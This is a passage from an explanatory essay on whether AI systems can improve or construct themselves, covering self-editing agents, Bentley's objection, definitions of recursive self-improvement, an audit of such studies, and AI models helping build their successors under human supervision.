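A language model also can't easily use its weights as a description of itself. In discussing *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xie notes that a complete description would include every weight, but a model can't read its weights while it computes an answer. An agent with access to the weight file could still copy it without understanding it, like von Neumann's copier. Improving the weights is harder and normally takes a training run.

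Evaluators can also limit these systems. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), agents that edit their own code slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The Cambridge team and its collaborators say their method avoids this limit. Yang told *Der Spiegel* (2026) that verification is the "real gap" on the way to autonomous systems, because an agent that can't tell whether its work is good may stop after the first loop. In the same article, Schmidhuber predicts that models will overcome the existing barriers.

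People also supply the hardware. An agent can write faster code for a graphics processor, but none of the agents described so far makes processors or generates electricity.

### Bentley's objection

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed five levels of self-improvement on the way to "the last AI built by humans". In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, published in October, Bentley objects that real self-improvement would require an AI system to control its training, its hardware and its testing in the real world. Current systems don't have that control, so in his view they don't improve themselves in the full sense.

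One reply is that no organism builds itself from nothing either. A plant needs light, water and minerals, and a bird doesn't make the twigs in its nest. Von Neumann's machine likewise took its parts, energy and laws of motion from its surroundings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues similarly that recursive improvement doesn't require a single program rewriting itself or complete independence from human infrastructure, but that anyone who claims it must specify how much people contribute, and where.

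This reply works well for hardware. An agent that needs processors and electricity can still construct a parser, just as a plant that needs minerals can still grow a leaf. The reply is weaker for training and testing, which are closer to the machinery of construction than to raw materials. A plant's cells contain the machinery that reads its genes, whereas an AI company usually controls the process that turns a design into trained weights.

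Bentley's objection therefore counts against the claim that AI systems can already build and improve complete successors without people, but not against the narrower claim that an agent can write a component and add it to its own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this with its patch check, even though people supplied the model, the tests and the computers.

### From adding parts to recursive improvement

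The archive's agent can read more files after it saves the binary parser, but it may write its next parser in exactly the same way. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that affect how the system produces its next improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a looser definition that requires only that a system help modify itself, keep the changes and use the revised version for later work and improvement. A judge needs to know which definition a developer is using.

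The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. It also finds that existing studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but an audit published soon afterwards supports its caution.

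*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, and found that researchers more often showed that the final system worked than that the improvement process would work again. In 60% of the studies, researchers tested the system on tasks that had played no part in choosing its changes, but in only 22% did they report and check at least two reruns of the whole process. In a hand-coded random sample, the figures were 45% and 14%.

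Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test to show that the process itself has improved. The archivist would run the original and revised procedures for writing parsers with the same starting agent, files and budget, then compare the agents they produced. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared earlier and later versions from identical starting points with equal budgets. The other claims may be true, but a better final agent could also result from more attempts or a better starting point.

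### When a model helps build its successor

AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate who led the work.

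The 26% is a share of research work, so it doesn't show how many components Claude designed or whether any of them went into a successor model. Leading a piece of work also doesn't mean deciding which work matters. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

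Suppose a model designs a new network layer, and its developer trains a new model with that layer. The layer survives restarts because it is in the new model's architecture. The new model uses it for every answer, and every copy contains it. So the layer has become part of the new model. If the layer also meets the criterion for construction, the older model has contributed a component to its successor.

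The case is still borderline because the company built the successor, although the older model may have designed the layer. People choose whether to train the successor, which data to use and whether to release it. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists other jobs that people do, such as scaling up small experimental models, finding new training data and checking for safety.

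The verdict also depends on where the judge draws the system's boundary. If the system is the model alone, most of the construction process is outside it. If the system is the whole company, including its staff, computers and models, it does build its own successor models, but it already did so before its models could write code. The boundary that matches the claim most closely includes the model and the agents and tools it runs. With that boundary, a fair verdict would be that the system constructed part of its successor, and the judge should list the decisions that people made.

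If the model instead writes a script that cleans the training data, the script may affect millions of the successor's weights without becoming part of the successor. The successor can't call it, and copies of the successor don't include it. The script is part of the process that built the successor, so it counts as self-construction only if the system the judge is assessing includes that process.
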